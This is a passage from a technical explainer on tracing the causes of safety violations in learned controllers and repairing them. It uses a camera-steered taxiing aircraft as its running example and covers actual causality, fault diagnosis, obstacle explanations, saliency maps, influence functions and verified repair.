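When an aircraft leaves the taxiway, the log will probably contain an alarm or a low confidence value from shortly before, which may be a result of the drift rather than its cause. In the shadow example, confidence falls only after the aircraft has drifted near the edge, so adding images of the taxiway's edge to the training set would not fix the shadow problem. The last alarm is also a poor guide to the cause, because a drifting aircraft fails one check after another, and the last to trigger may simply have the loosest threshold.

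Collecting more violations doesn't necessarily reveal their cause. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, gives the example of a student who always wears a green jacket and fails several exams. A purely statistical diagnosis would identify the jacket as the cause. To rule it out, someone has to change the jacket, keep everything else the same and see whether the student still fails.

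### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a similar test in 1973, under which A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. The shadow counts as a cause because without it, the network steers correctly and the aircraft stays within about 3.4 m of the line. The network's commands also count, since correct steering angles would have kept the aircraft on the taxiway despite the shadow. Most violations have several causes in this sense, so someone still has to decide which one to repair.

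The test gives wrong answers when there is more than one way for the outcome to happen. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* illustrates this with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match alone would burn the forest down, so removing just one doesn't prevent the fire, and the test identifies neither arsonist as a cause. On the taxiway, the steering motor might jam in the straight-ahead position just as the shadow leads the network to steer straight ahead. Fixing only the motor or only the network's output would still leave the aircraft drifting.

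In another of its examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so under the test Suzy's throw is not a cause.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory, actual causality, that handles both cases. It explains one past event, whereas most causal statistics estimates what tends to cause what. The investigator describes the event with variables, such as whether the shadow was there and whether the motor worked, and with rules for how the outcome depends on them. In Halpern's simplified version of 2015, a set of facts is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

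1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing those facts changes the outcome, while the investigator holds other facts as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The two matches together are an actual cause of the fire, and each match is part of that cause. For the bottle, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would then have survived, so her throw is the cause.

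### Faulty components

After a violation, the log may show several faults, some of which had nothing to do with it. Standard model-based diagnosis includes these irrelevant faults because it computes minimal sets of faults that are consistent with everything observed. In *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* (SAFECOMP 2026), Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues keep only the faults that help explain why a particular property failed, an approach they call property violation diagnosis.

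In the example, a building has two rooms. Room A has three lights, A1 to A3, on one switch, and an emergency light that should always be on. Room B has a light on the same switch as A1 to A3, but it comes on only when a sensor detects motion. A broken light affects only itself, while a broken switch turns off every light connected to it.

| Property | Observation | Relevant faults |
|---|---|---|
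| If the switch is on, A1 and A2 are on | A2 is on; A1 and A3 are off | A1 |
| The same | The switch is on; A1, A2 and A3 are all off | The switch, A1 or A2 |
| The emergency light is on | The switch is on; room A is dark | The emergency light |
| If the switch is on, A1 is on, and so is B's light if there is motion | The switch is on; both lights are off; B's light is broken; there is no motion | The switch or A1 |

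In the first row, A1 and A3 must both be broken, because A2 shows that the switch works. The method tests each fault by repairing it in the model and dropping any observation that the repair contradicts. The model still implies that the property fails when A3 is repaired, but not when A1 is repaired, so only A1 is relevant. In the last row, B's light is certainly broken, but it would have been off anyway because nobody was moving.

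One of the method's two assumptions is that the property holds whenever no component is faulty. If this is false, the method can return an empty diagnosis, meaning that the violation can occur without a fault. This is a serious problem for a learned controller, because a network can run exactly as trained and still steer an aircraft off the taxiway. The builder therefore has to define a fault such as "the command is more than 1° from the correct angle", which the monitor can check using its independent position estimate.

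The other assumption is that an extra fault never restores the property. If one sometimes does, the absence of a fault can be part of the cause, but the method ignores absences. Control loops can break this assumption. For example, if the network commands a sharp turn off the taxiway, a motor that jams straight ahead may keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

Bozzano and colleagues do most of the computation in advance, for a given property and set of sensors. They tested the method on household wiring and on a power system with three to five generators, using randomly chosen faults. The advance computation took between 0.3 seconds and 21 minutes, and each diagnosis took at most 0.04 seconds. Depending on the system, between 24% and 80% of the standard diagnoses contained irrelevant faults. The method removed an average of about two to four faults from each of these, and up to nine.

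In one generator case, bus 1 (a distribution point for power) had to work whenever generator 1 or 2 was on. Generator 1 was running, but bus 1 was dead, and the circuit breakers for both generators had stuck open. The method named only generator 1's breaker as the cause, because generator 2 was off.

These run times are short enough to use the method during operation, but it does not yet represent when events happen. It can represent that a motor jammed and that the aircraft crossed the limit, but not that the motor jammed two seconds after the crossing. Until it can, an investigator has to check the order of events separately.

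### Objects in the scene

Sometimes every component works and the surroundings cause the violation. The paper with the arsonist example studies a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. Its method treats the network as a black box, removes obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the car still crashes in the same way.

A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash by itself but no longer does so if any obstacle is removed. In 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, the smallest such set had a median size of two or three, which leaves fewer obstacles to examine when working out why the controller failed.

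But a sufficient explanation doesn't show how to prevent the crash. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash without the others, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 still cause it. Removing 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two can't cause it by themselves.

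The set {1, 3} is called a necessary explanation because removing all of it changes the outcome and removing only part of it does not. The name is a little misleading, because a crash can have several necessary explanations, and a repair doesn't have to address any particular one. Removing obstacle 6 also prevents the car from hitting it, but that explains little. An engineer who wants more test cases can keep a sufficient set and vary everything else, while a necessary set is the better starting point for a repair.

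On the taxiway, the equivalent might be a worn centreline that misleads the network when combined with either a shadow or rubber marks. If the airport cleaned off only the rubber, the same violation would happen again the next time there was a shadow.

Checking every combination takes too long, because 19 obstacles form 524,288 possible sets and each set requires a simulation. The method therefore ranks the obstacles by degree of responsibility, a term that has no legal or moral meaning here. An obstacle's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. An obstacle whose removal is enough by itself has a responsibility of 1, obstacles 1 and 3 above have 1/2 each, and an obstacle in no necessary explanation has 0.

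Exact values would require the same long search, so Yaacov and colleagues estimate them from 50 random changes to the scene and then try the highest-ranked obstacles first. They compared this with a search in order of size on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles each. The ranking reduced the number of simulation runs in every setting, from 264 to 60 on one wide track with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on a curved road with 19.

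They also tested whether necessary explanations help to find a safe version of a crash scene. Their method used 400 runs per crash and moved only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. They compared it with a random search and with DeCaF, which learns a model of the car's behaviour from earlier runs. In the simpler simulator, the new method and the random search succeeded every time. In the harder one, the new method had the highest success rate in every setting. Its safe scenes were also closer to the original than those of either of the other methods in 74 of 75 settings, so they contained fewer unnecessary changes.

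Counting obstacles treats a nudge and a complete removal as equal. A companion paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), replaces 1/k with 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the original scene and the closest scene that avoids the crash by changing a minimal set of obstacles, including the one in question. In one crash, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were the only sufficient explanation, but removing any one of five obstacles avoided the crash.

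| Obstacle | In the sufficient explanation | Responsibility | Distance-weighted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | No | 1 | 0.38 |
| 7 | Yes | 1 | 0.55 |
| 8 | Yes | 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | Yes | 1 | 0.66 |

Obstacle 8's value of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of 0.11, and obstacle 0's value of 0.36 to a distance of 1.78, so a far smaller change was enough for obstacle 8. The new ranking puts the three obstacles in the explanation first. The table also shows why investigators have to simulate a removal instead of deducing its effect. Obstacle 0 isn't needed to reproduce the crash, yet removing it prevents the crash, presumably because the car then approaches the other obstacles along a different path.

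In tests on the same two simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles, the search generally needed fewer runs to find a sufficient explanation with the distance-weighted ranking than with the simple one. When a crash had several explanations, the distance-weighted ranking also placed their obstacles higher in the list in 74 of 75 settings and tied in the other. The ranking affects only the speed of the search, because the algorithm checks each explanation by simulation before returning it.

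Distance is easy to define when every change is a shift in position. Comparing a shadow that moves by 0.5 m with a heading that changes by 2° requires a conversion between metres and degrees, and a different conversion can reverse which change ranks as larger. An investigator should therefore report the changes themselves alongside any score.

### The learned controller's commands

If the scene was ordinary and the hardware worked, suspicion falls on the network. Its weights can't be read as reasons, so Lu and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, look at its behaviour instead. They ask which of its responses to which inputs caused the violation, and proceed as follows:

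1. Divide the possible inputs and outputs into cells and write the controller as a table with one output cell for each input cell. Refine the cells until a simulation with the table also breaks the property.
2. Try random tables until one satisfies the property.
3. Move that table back towards the original, one small step at a time, and keep each step only if the property still holds.
4. Report the entries that still differ. The original outputs in those entries are the cause, and the new outputs are a suggested repair.

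*Causal Repair* (2023) describes a test on the underpowered car from the confidence composition experiments, which had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The controller was a small network that failed from a standing start in the valley. The table had 20 output cells and 252 input cells, one for each combination of a position range and a speed range. The search found three tables that worked, and the car reached the top with each after step 3. Step 3 took about two and a half hours for one table, or 83 minutes with a faster search, and simulation took almost all of this time.

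The repair succeeded but gave only a vague diagnosis, because the first repaired table differed from the original in 153 of the 252 cells (61%). A run of 110 steps can pass through at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the 153 changes can't have affected the repaired run. An investigator could discard those changes by restoring every cell that the run never visits. The repair also covers only one starting position, and the new table might fail from others.

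If 3,838 tables in a row fail, the method gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all tables would work, and suggests looking for the cause elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the controller didn't cause the violation. The car's controller has about 10^328 possible tables, so 0.1% of them is still about 10^325. Most random tables also steer erratically, so thousands of failures are not surprising.

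The method can also make the opposite error, because its search accepts any commands that prevent the violation, including ones that compensate for another component's fault. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's steering motor always turns the wheel 3° too far right. A table that commands 3° further left would keep the aircraft on the taxiway, and the method would identify the network's commands as the cause even though they were all correct. It's better to start by comparing the recorded commands with the correct ones. If they differ, replaying the run with the correct commands shows whether the error caused the violation.

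A table of images would also be impossibly large, even for the 128-pixel network. A builder could instead divide the taxiing aircraft's offset and heading into cells, and have the simulator draw the image for each cell with the recorded light and shadow. An engineer could then act on a result such as "the commands were wrong when the aircraft was 2 to 4 m right of the line in this light".

### Saliency maps

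A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a network's output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others blur or cover a patch and measure the effect, and still others trace the output back through the network's layers. These maps are popular because they are quick to make and easy to look at. But each map covers one output for one image, while a violation results from many commands in a row.

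Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. Some methods produced maps strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed. However, guided backpropagation passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on redesigned tasks. The checks may therefore be too weak to show which method is best, though a method that fails them is unsuitable for diagnosis.

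*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) is more relevant to controllers. It reviews 46 claims about game-playing networks that researchers had based on saliency maps, and finds that only three came with further experimental evidence. It then tests three saliency-based claims by changing the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that networks learn to aim through a gap in the wall. The saliency map did highlight the gap, but when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting didn't reliably follow it. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score in four ways worsened play to different degrees, but the highlighting stayed much the same. Moving enemies closer had almost no effect on how strongly the map highlighted them, which counts against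 the third claim, that the network watches nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't be trusted to explain behaviour.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) accept much of this criticism but argue that maps are informative when used more carefully. They add up the highlighting for each object over many images, compare networks under controlled conditions and follow the changes during training. They also repeat the analysis with other saliency methods and test whether the highlighting matches behaviour.

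Their best evidence also comes from Breakout. In networks trained with two of the four algorithms, about 60% of the highlighting was on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two. Changing the colour of the bricks made the first group fail almost completely at some stages of training but hardly affected the second. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks affected neither group. The maps had correctly shown a weakness that couldn't be seen in the game scores.

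Another of their results is less certain. A simulated arm learned to press buttons, and the maps suggested that it relied on memorised positions instead of looking at the buttons. The maps highlighted the buttons more in networks trained with moving buttons, which fits this explanation, but moving the buttons in front of the original networks would have been a more direct test.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. In both studies, changing the game answered the question, and the map was at most a guide to what to change. If a map highlights the shadow in the frame where the steering first goes wrong, the investigator has a good reason to remove the shadow in a replay. He and colleagues moved a black square around the NASA tracker's camera image and recorded where it made whole runs fail, which tells an investigator more than an ordinary map does.

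Saliency maps can also serve as a warning signal, as in *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), which monitors a self-driving system. In a later comparison, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), ensembles detected most failures without false alarms and outperformed saliency maps. An ensemble is therefore the safer choice for the warning signal.

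Some recent driving models also write out reasons for their actions, and these reasons are at least as easy to over-trust. A human evaluation in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that they can look plausible but be only loosely connected to what the car does. A recorder can store the reasons as leads for an investigator to test.

### What a replay needs

All these causal methods depend on a model or simulator faithful to the real system. The obstacle studies avoid this problem because their crashes happened in the simulator. An investigator with a real violation should first replay it in the simulator with nothing changed. If the simulated aircraft stays on the taxiway, removing the shadow can't show whether it caused the violation, and the investigator has to find out what the simulator lacks. A replay could also end in the same violation for a different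 reason, so the simulated path and commands should match the recorded ones throughout.

Runs also have to be repeatable. Lu and colleagues assume a deterministic simulator, and the obstacle studies assume that only the scene affects the outcome. Gusts, sensor noise and controllers that choose commands at random break these assumptions. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway in 60% of replays whatever the investigator changes, a useless change will seem to have prevented the violation in 40% of single replays. Investigators can address this by storing the random seeds where possible, running each version perhaps 100 times and comparing the violation rates.

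The definition of the outcome matters as much as the simulator. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* describes a car that still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but in a different place. If any crash counts as the same outcome, the obstacle wrongly appears irrelevant to the first crash. If only an identical path counts, even a tiny change alters the outcome and no explanation is possible. The paper therefore groups crashes by the obstacle the car hits. For the taxiing aircraft, a reasonable definition would be "leaves on the right within ten seconds of the first wrong command". The investigator must also check that a changed run is safe, because leaving on the left would count as a different outcome but would still need a repair.

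A related mistake is to blame things that the controller never encountered. A car that crashes early on the track has not encountered the later obstacles, so they can't have caused the crash. Those obstacles still have to stay in the simulation, because a car that avoids the first crash may hit one of them.

An investigator can also change more than intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. Brightening the whole image removes the shadow but also changes how the grass and markings look. Painting over the shadow may leave an edge unlike anything in the training data, which could make the network fail for a new reason. Moving the sun in the simulator usually has fewer side effects, though it also moves every other shadow. If two ways of removing the shadow give different results, neither is safe to rely on.

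An analysis can only find causes among the things it varies. The obstacle studies keep the shape of the track fixed, so their explanations are established only for that track. Replays that vary the shadow, the motor and the brakes can show that the shadow misled the network, but not that this happened because the training set had no afternoon images. To test that, engineers have to change the training data and retrain the network.

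## Tracing a violation to training data and repairing the controller

A few retraining runs may be enough to test whether one suspected gap in the training set, such as missing afternoon images, caused the violation. But a faulty demonstration could be any of hundreds or thousands, and retraining without each one in turn soon takes too long. Influence functions estimate the results of all these runs from a single trained network.

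### How influence functions work

Koh and Liang brought influence functions from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They calculate the rate at which the model changes when one training example is given slightly more weight. Removing one of n examples is the same as changing its weight by −1/n, so they multiply this rate by −1/n to estimate the effect of removal.

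Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, apply this to controllers trained by imitation. The influence of a demonstration z on a quantity Q, such as the size of the violation, is:

I(z, Q) = −∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the trained network's weights. Reading the formula from right to left:

- ∇ℓ(z, θ) describes how the error on demonstration z would change if each weight rose slightly.
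- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training error. It describes how firmly the whole training set holds the weights in place, and its inverse converts the pull of one demonstration into a movement of the weights.
- ∇Q(θ) describes how the violation would change if each weight rose slightly.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights towards lower error.

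A positive influence means that the demonstration made the violation worse.

Suppose a controller has a single weight w and steers a taxiing aircraft w degrees left for every metre it is right of the line. Ten demonstrations start 1 m right of the line. The expert steers 0.8° left in nine of them and, by mistake, 1.2° right in the tenth. Training on half the squared error gives w = 0.6, the average of the ten steering angles, and H = 1. On a later run the aircraft reaches an offset of 5.3 m. In simulation, raising w by 0.1 reduces this offset by 0.2 m, so ∇Q = −2.

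For the faulty demonstration, ∇ℓ is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, and the influence is 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. Removing it should therefore reduce the largest offset by 3.6/10 = 0.36 m, to 4.94 m, which is within the limit. Removing one of the good demonstrations should increase the offset by 0.04 m. Retraining without the faulty demonstration gives w = 0.8 and an offset of 4.9 m, so the estimate is slightly off even here.

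For a network with 4,500 weights, H has about 20 million entries. Li and colleagues approximate the product they need with a few steps of an iterative method instead of inverting H.

### Three ways to measure the violation

The standard method sets Q to the controller's error on a single command, which ignores the closed loop. Li and colleagues propose three alternatives.

Safety influence measures how far the run went past the safety limit. If g is positive beyond the limit and negative inside it, each time step contributes (1/β) log(1 + e^(βg)), a smooth version of the overshoot. For the taxiing aircraft, g = |p| − 5. With β = 2, a step at an offset of 6 m counts with a factor of 0.88, one at 5 m with 0.5 and one at 3 m with 0.02, so the result depends almost entirely on steps near or beyond the limit.

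The published formula measures each command's effect only one time step ahead. In the taxiing formulas, a steering command changes the heading in the next step but the offset only in the step after that, so the safety influence of every demonstration would be zero. A builder could measure the effect over more steps, or use a g that includes sideways speed, such as B − 1 with the barrier certificate B from earlier.

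Trajectory influence adds up the command errors over the whole run. Each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, because early errors have longer to compound. If the shadow appears ten seconds into a recording with 20 steps a second, the first wrong command counts only 13% as much as the first command in the recording. So it's better to start the sum just before the first wrong command.

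Propagated influence also multiplies each step by how much a small disturbance at the start of the run would have grown by then, which requires a model of the motion. Like trajectory influence, it requires the correct command at every step of the failed run. The taxiing monitor could calculate these commands from its independent position estimate.

The combined score rescales all three to a range from 0 to 1 and averages them. For robots without a motion model, *CUPID* (2025) offers another way to estimate how much a whole demonstration influenced a whole run. It builds this estimate from how much each demonstrated action influenced the probability of the actions the robot took.

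### Tests with faulty demonstrations

Li and colleagues tested the combined score on six simulated systems. For each, they trained a small network, with 64 hidden units per layer, on 100 demonstrations. They made 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the demonstrations faulty and measured how well the score identified them. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 for guessing) when 10% of the demonstrations were faulty, averaged over three random seeds.

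| System | Standard method | IF-CPS | Spread of IF-CPS across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Pendulum | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LunarLander, a landing game | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Quadrotor flying a figure of eight | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Heating control for several zones | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Chemical reactor | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues report that IF-CPS beat the standard method in 18 of 24 combinations of system and fault rate, tied in 2 and lost in 4, although the averages in their table give 20 wins, 3 ties and 1 loss. The standard method is a weak baseline, since it did worse than guessing in 11 of the 24. IF-CPS did better than guessing in 22, but often only slightly. On the pendulum, its AUROC fell from 1.00 with 10% faulty demonstrations to 0.53 with 15%. The researchers suspect that a high share of faulty demonstrations distorts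 the Hessian, but they haven't tested this.

The quadrotor result is less reassuring than its average AUROC of 0.67 suggests. With three seeds, a spread of 0.47 is possible only if two seeds scored about 1 and the third about 0. The method therefore ranked nearly every faulty demonstration above every good one for two seeds and reversed that order for the third. An investigator with one failed network can't tell from the scores which case applies.

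The researchers also counted how many of 20 faulty demonstrations were among the 30% with the highest scores. The counts ranged from 12 on LunarLander to 20 on the quadrotor (presumably with one of the good seeds). A random 30% would include about 6. The scores can therefore help decide which demonstrations a person should inspect first, but deleting the top 30% without inspecting them would throw away many good ones.

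### What an influence score can't establish

The formula is exact only under conditions that neural networks rarely meet. *TUCO* (2026), which uses influence functions to select robot demonstrations, lists a twice-differentiable training loss and an invertible Hessian. The network must also have reached a minimum of that loss. Li and colleagues stop training early and use activation functions with a sharp corner, so their networks don't strictly meet these conditions.

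*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies incomplete training as one of two large sources of error in attribution. The other is the assumption that retraining would start from the finished weights, when engineers would normally start afresh. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods, including influence functions, gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. Averaging scores across several networks helps with both the error from the starting weights and the randomness in training.

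In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually direct test of influence methods on language models. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, retrained the model, and kept the cases in which it had lost the ability. They then checked how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential on the original model came from the removed set. In their largest models, the best method scored 86% for one pattern, 30% for another and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, but a simple keyword search scored 100% for the pattern on which the best method scored 30%. They warn that influence scores can lead to unwarranted blame.

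Nobody has run this test on a steering network, but an investigator can make the same comparison. Alongside the influence ranking, they should list the demonstrations closest to the failed run by the distance score, which takes little compute and may work better than the ranking.

Removing one demonstration at a time also misses a fault that several demonstrations share. If ten demonstrations contain the same steering mistake, removing any one of them leaves nine, and the controller barely changes. The investigator should remove all the suspects together, retrain with several seeds, and compare the resulting controllers with ones retrained after removing the same number of demonstrations at random.

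More fundamentally, influence functions can rank only the demonstrations in the training set. If it has no afternoon images, some demonstrations will still rank highest, perhaps morning runs in which the expert correctly steered straight ahead. Removing them would make the controller worse. *Physical AI* notes that demonstrations also don't cover the unfamiliar states a controller reaches through its own errors, and advises checking data coverage when imitation fails. It also distinguishes varied demonstrations from repeated ones, which matters here because another thousand morning runs would not teach the network about shadows.

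The investigator should therefore check whether the training data covers the situation before looking for a faulty demonstration. If the images at the first wrong command are far from all the training images, the likely repair is to add data. If they are close to several demonstrations with bad commands, those demonstrations probably need to be corrected or removed.

### Repair from a monitor's warnings

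New demonstrations from an expert are expensive, and the expert may rarely encounter the situations where the controller fails. A monitor finds these situations automatically while the controller runs. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses data from the backup controller to adjust the learned controller as little as possible, so that it needs fewer interventions. This suits a backup that performs the task cautiously. But the taxiing aircraft's backup only brakes, so the network would learn to stop at shadows instead of steering past them.

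Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, don't need a backup or a model of the motion, only a way to run the system. Their method starts with a controller and a barrier certificate that engineers have trained together:

1. Run the system from many random starting states.
2. Let a monitor flag every state that is unsafe or breaks one of the certificate's conditions. A predictive version also estimates how soon this could happen.
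3. Retrain the controller and the certificate on the flagged states, with a penalty for each broken condition.
4. Repeat until the monitor finds no more violations.

The main test used a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 others. The safety rate is the share of time the drone spends outside the unsafe region, averaged over 50 runs.

| Controller | Flagged states | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
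| Before repair | – | 93.99% |
| Repaired from unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% |
| Repaired from unsafe states and broken certificate conditions | 548 | 99.13% |

The certificate improved the repair even though it supplied fewer examples, probably because its conditions fail before a collision, when a better command can still help. Yu and colleagues don't report a loss of performance. Another test also used a certificate for reaching the destination, and the repaired drone arrived in fewer steps on average.

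The 99.13% figure is the share of time the drone spent outside the unsafe region, so it doesn't show how many runs were free of violations. The monitored runs lasted two minutes. If the test runs did too, the drone still spent an average of about one second per run in the unsafe region. About 9% of the time, the repaired certificate also violated its condition on how B may change, so it doesn't prove safety. Yu and colleagues say that a repaired controller could be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

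### Repairs that break something else

All of a network's commands depend on the same weights, so a change that corrects its behavior in one situation can spoil it in another. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues measured this in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023), using the underwater vehicle and underpowered car from the confidence composition tests. They divided the starting states into small regions and used a verifier to prove some of them safe. Then they changed the weights at random and generally kept the changes that helped the failing regions. One version of the method also rejected any change that made a test run from a protected region fail.

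| | Underwater vehicle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions proved safe before repair | 141 | 366 |
| Of these, no longer proved safe after unprotected repair | 9 | 29 |
| The same after protected repair | 0 | 0 |
| Regions with failures before repair | 896 | 523 |
| Of these, repaired without protection | 730 | 189 |
| Repaired with protection | 730 | 123 |

Protecting safe regions during the repair left no additional regions unrepaired on the underwater vehicle, but it left 66 more unrepaired on the car. This is usually a good trade, because operators can avoid a region they know is unsafe but will rely on one that was previously safe. Lu and colleagues protected each region using only 100 sampled starting states, which can miss failures between the samples, so they reran the verifier on every region after the repair.

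Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid the side effects of shared weights. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and issue one command per cell:

1. Calculate, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could reach.
2. If this region touches an unsafe state, look for a different command that avoids it. If it's already too late, go back one step and search again from there.
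3. Choose one command per cell that satisfies all the requirements found so far, staying close to the original commands.
4. Patch only those cells, then repeat the calculation from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The procedure ends with either a controller that passes verification or the answer "unknown". In the cruise-control test, a car had to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Before the repair, five controllers crashed in 12.2% to 33.4% of test runs. After the repair, none crashed, and the verifier proved that none would, however long they ran. The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because each collision had carried a 2,000-point penalty.

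The patches changed the command in about 8% of states. Retraining the same controllers on the verifier's findings also led to a proof, but changed the command in 97% of states. Another baseline trained a conventional network further with a reward for keeping its distance. None of its five runs became fully safe, and the original reward fell substantially in some of them.

On a spacecraft-docking task, the worst of three controllers was safe in only 75.9% of test runs. After ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, the controller was provably safe until docking and its reward was slightly higher. In a third test, a car with two obstacles had no failures in 1,000 runs but still failed verification. The repair changed 39 cells, some of which the car almost never visits. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether these cells were rare dangers or were flagged because the calculation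 was overcautious.

These systems have two to four state variables and a known model of motion. The proofs also assume that the controller receives the true state. Such a patch could correct a bad steering command for a known offset and heading, but it could not fix a camera network that mistakes a shadow for the centreline. The builder still needs afternoon images to fix that network.

### What a repair does to the existing evidence

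A safety case is the argument, with its supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. After a repair, the builder has to identify which of that evidence depended on the old controller. The repair invalidates the evidence about the network's behaviour, but tests of the brakes, the position sensor and the backup's stopping distance usually remain valid.

Calibration data apply only to the version of the network they were collected from. Retraining changes the steering errors, so the 1° bound from the conformal prediction example might become 0.6° or 1.4°. It also changes the internal values used to compute a distance score, so the old alarm threshold may be far too high or too low.

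A local patch leaves the commands and errors unchanged outside the patched cells. But the patched aircraft continues on runs that used to end on the grass, and reaches states that the old calibration runs never included. The monitor may also catch a smaller share of the new controller's mistakes, as in the driving study by Terrosi and colleagues. A barrier certificate also needs rechecking, because the condition that B doesn't rise depends on the commands.

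Once engineers have used the recorded violation for retraining, they can't use it as calibration or test data, because the network will probably do better on it than on shadows it has never seen. They still need to replay it, since a repair that fails there has not worked. They should also keep the old network, because nobody can repeat the original diagnosis without it.

The count of safe runs also restarts at zero, so a builder who relied on 3,000 runs without a violation needs 3,000 new ones as part of the full retest. Builders therefore have good reason to combine several minor repairs into one release. For a serious fault, they can restrict operation in the meantime, for example by forbidding afternoon taxiing. This leaves the network unchanged, so the evidence from morning runs still holds.

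## A violation diagnosed from start to finish

The taxiing aircraft's monitor checks its position ten times a second, using GPS and inertial sensors, and brakes once the aircraft is 4 m from the centreline. The safety argument relies on the aircraft pointing at most 2° outward at that moment. Braking from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 25 m, so the aircraft should move another 0.87 m sideways and stop 4.87 m from the centreline, just inside the 5 m limit. On one bright afternoon, however, it stops 6.7 m from the centreline.

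All figures for this aircraft are illustrative. To keep the sums short, the brakes respond at once and the aircraft turns to a new heading instantly. (With the nosewheel at 3°, a real turn of 6° would take about a second.)

### The record

Time zero is the moment the aircraft crosses the limit. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the steering commands from five networks. Only the first network steers the aircraft.

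| Time | Offset | Heading outward | Speed | Image check | Disagreement | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.0 s | 0.40 m | 0° | 10 m/s | Fails (glare) | 0.1° | Network |
| −4.5 s | 0.40 m | 6° | 10 m/s | Fails | 2.5° | Network |
| −1.0 s | 4.06 m | 6° | 10 m/s | Fails | 2.7° | Backup takes over |
| 0 s | 5.00 m | 6° | 8 m/s | Fails | 2.6° | Backup |
| +4.0 s | 6.67 m | 6° | 0 m/s | Fails | 2.6° | Backup |

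The monitor stores the result of the image check and the disagreement, but no switching rule uses either. The rest of the violation report is short:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The offset never exceeds 5 m |
| Worst margin | −1.67 m, on stopping |
| Time beyond the limit | 4 s moving, then stationary until towed |
| Braking | 2.0 m/s², as assumed |
| Position error | Below 0.1 m, checked against tyre marks |
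| Heading when braking began | 6°, against an assumed maximum of 2° |
| Steering motor | Followed every command within 0.1 s |
| Human actions | None |
| Safety confidence | Not calculated on this aircraft |
| Versions | Network 7, monitor 3, calibration set 4 |

The source of the position figures matters because glare could also spoil a camera-based estimate. The camera-based method in *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* had a median sideways error of 0.07 m over 60 simulated test runs, but it failed to settle on the right position in nine of them, mostly on long straights with no markings in view.

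### The arithmetic

Sideways speed: 10 × sin 6° = 1.045 m/s, or about 1.05 m/s

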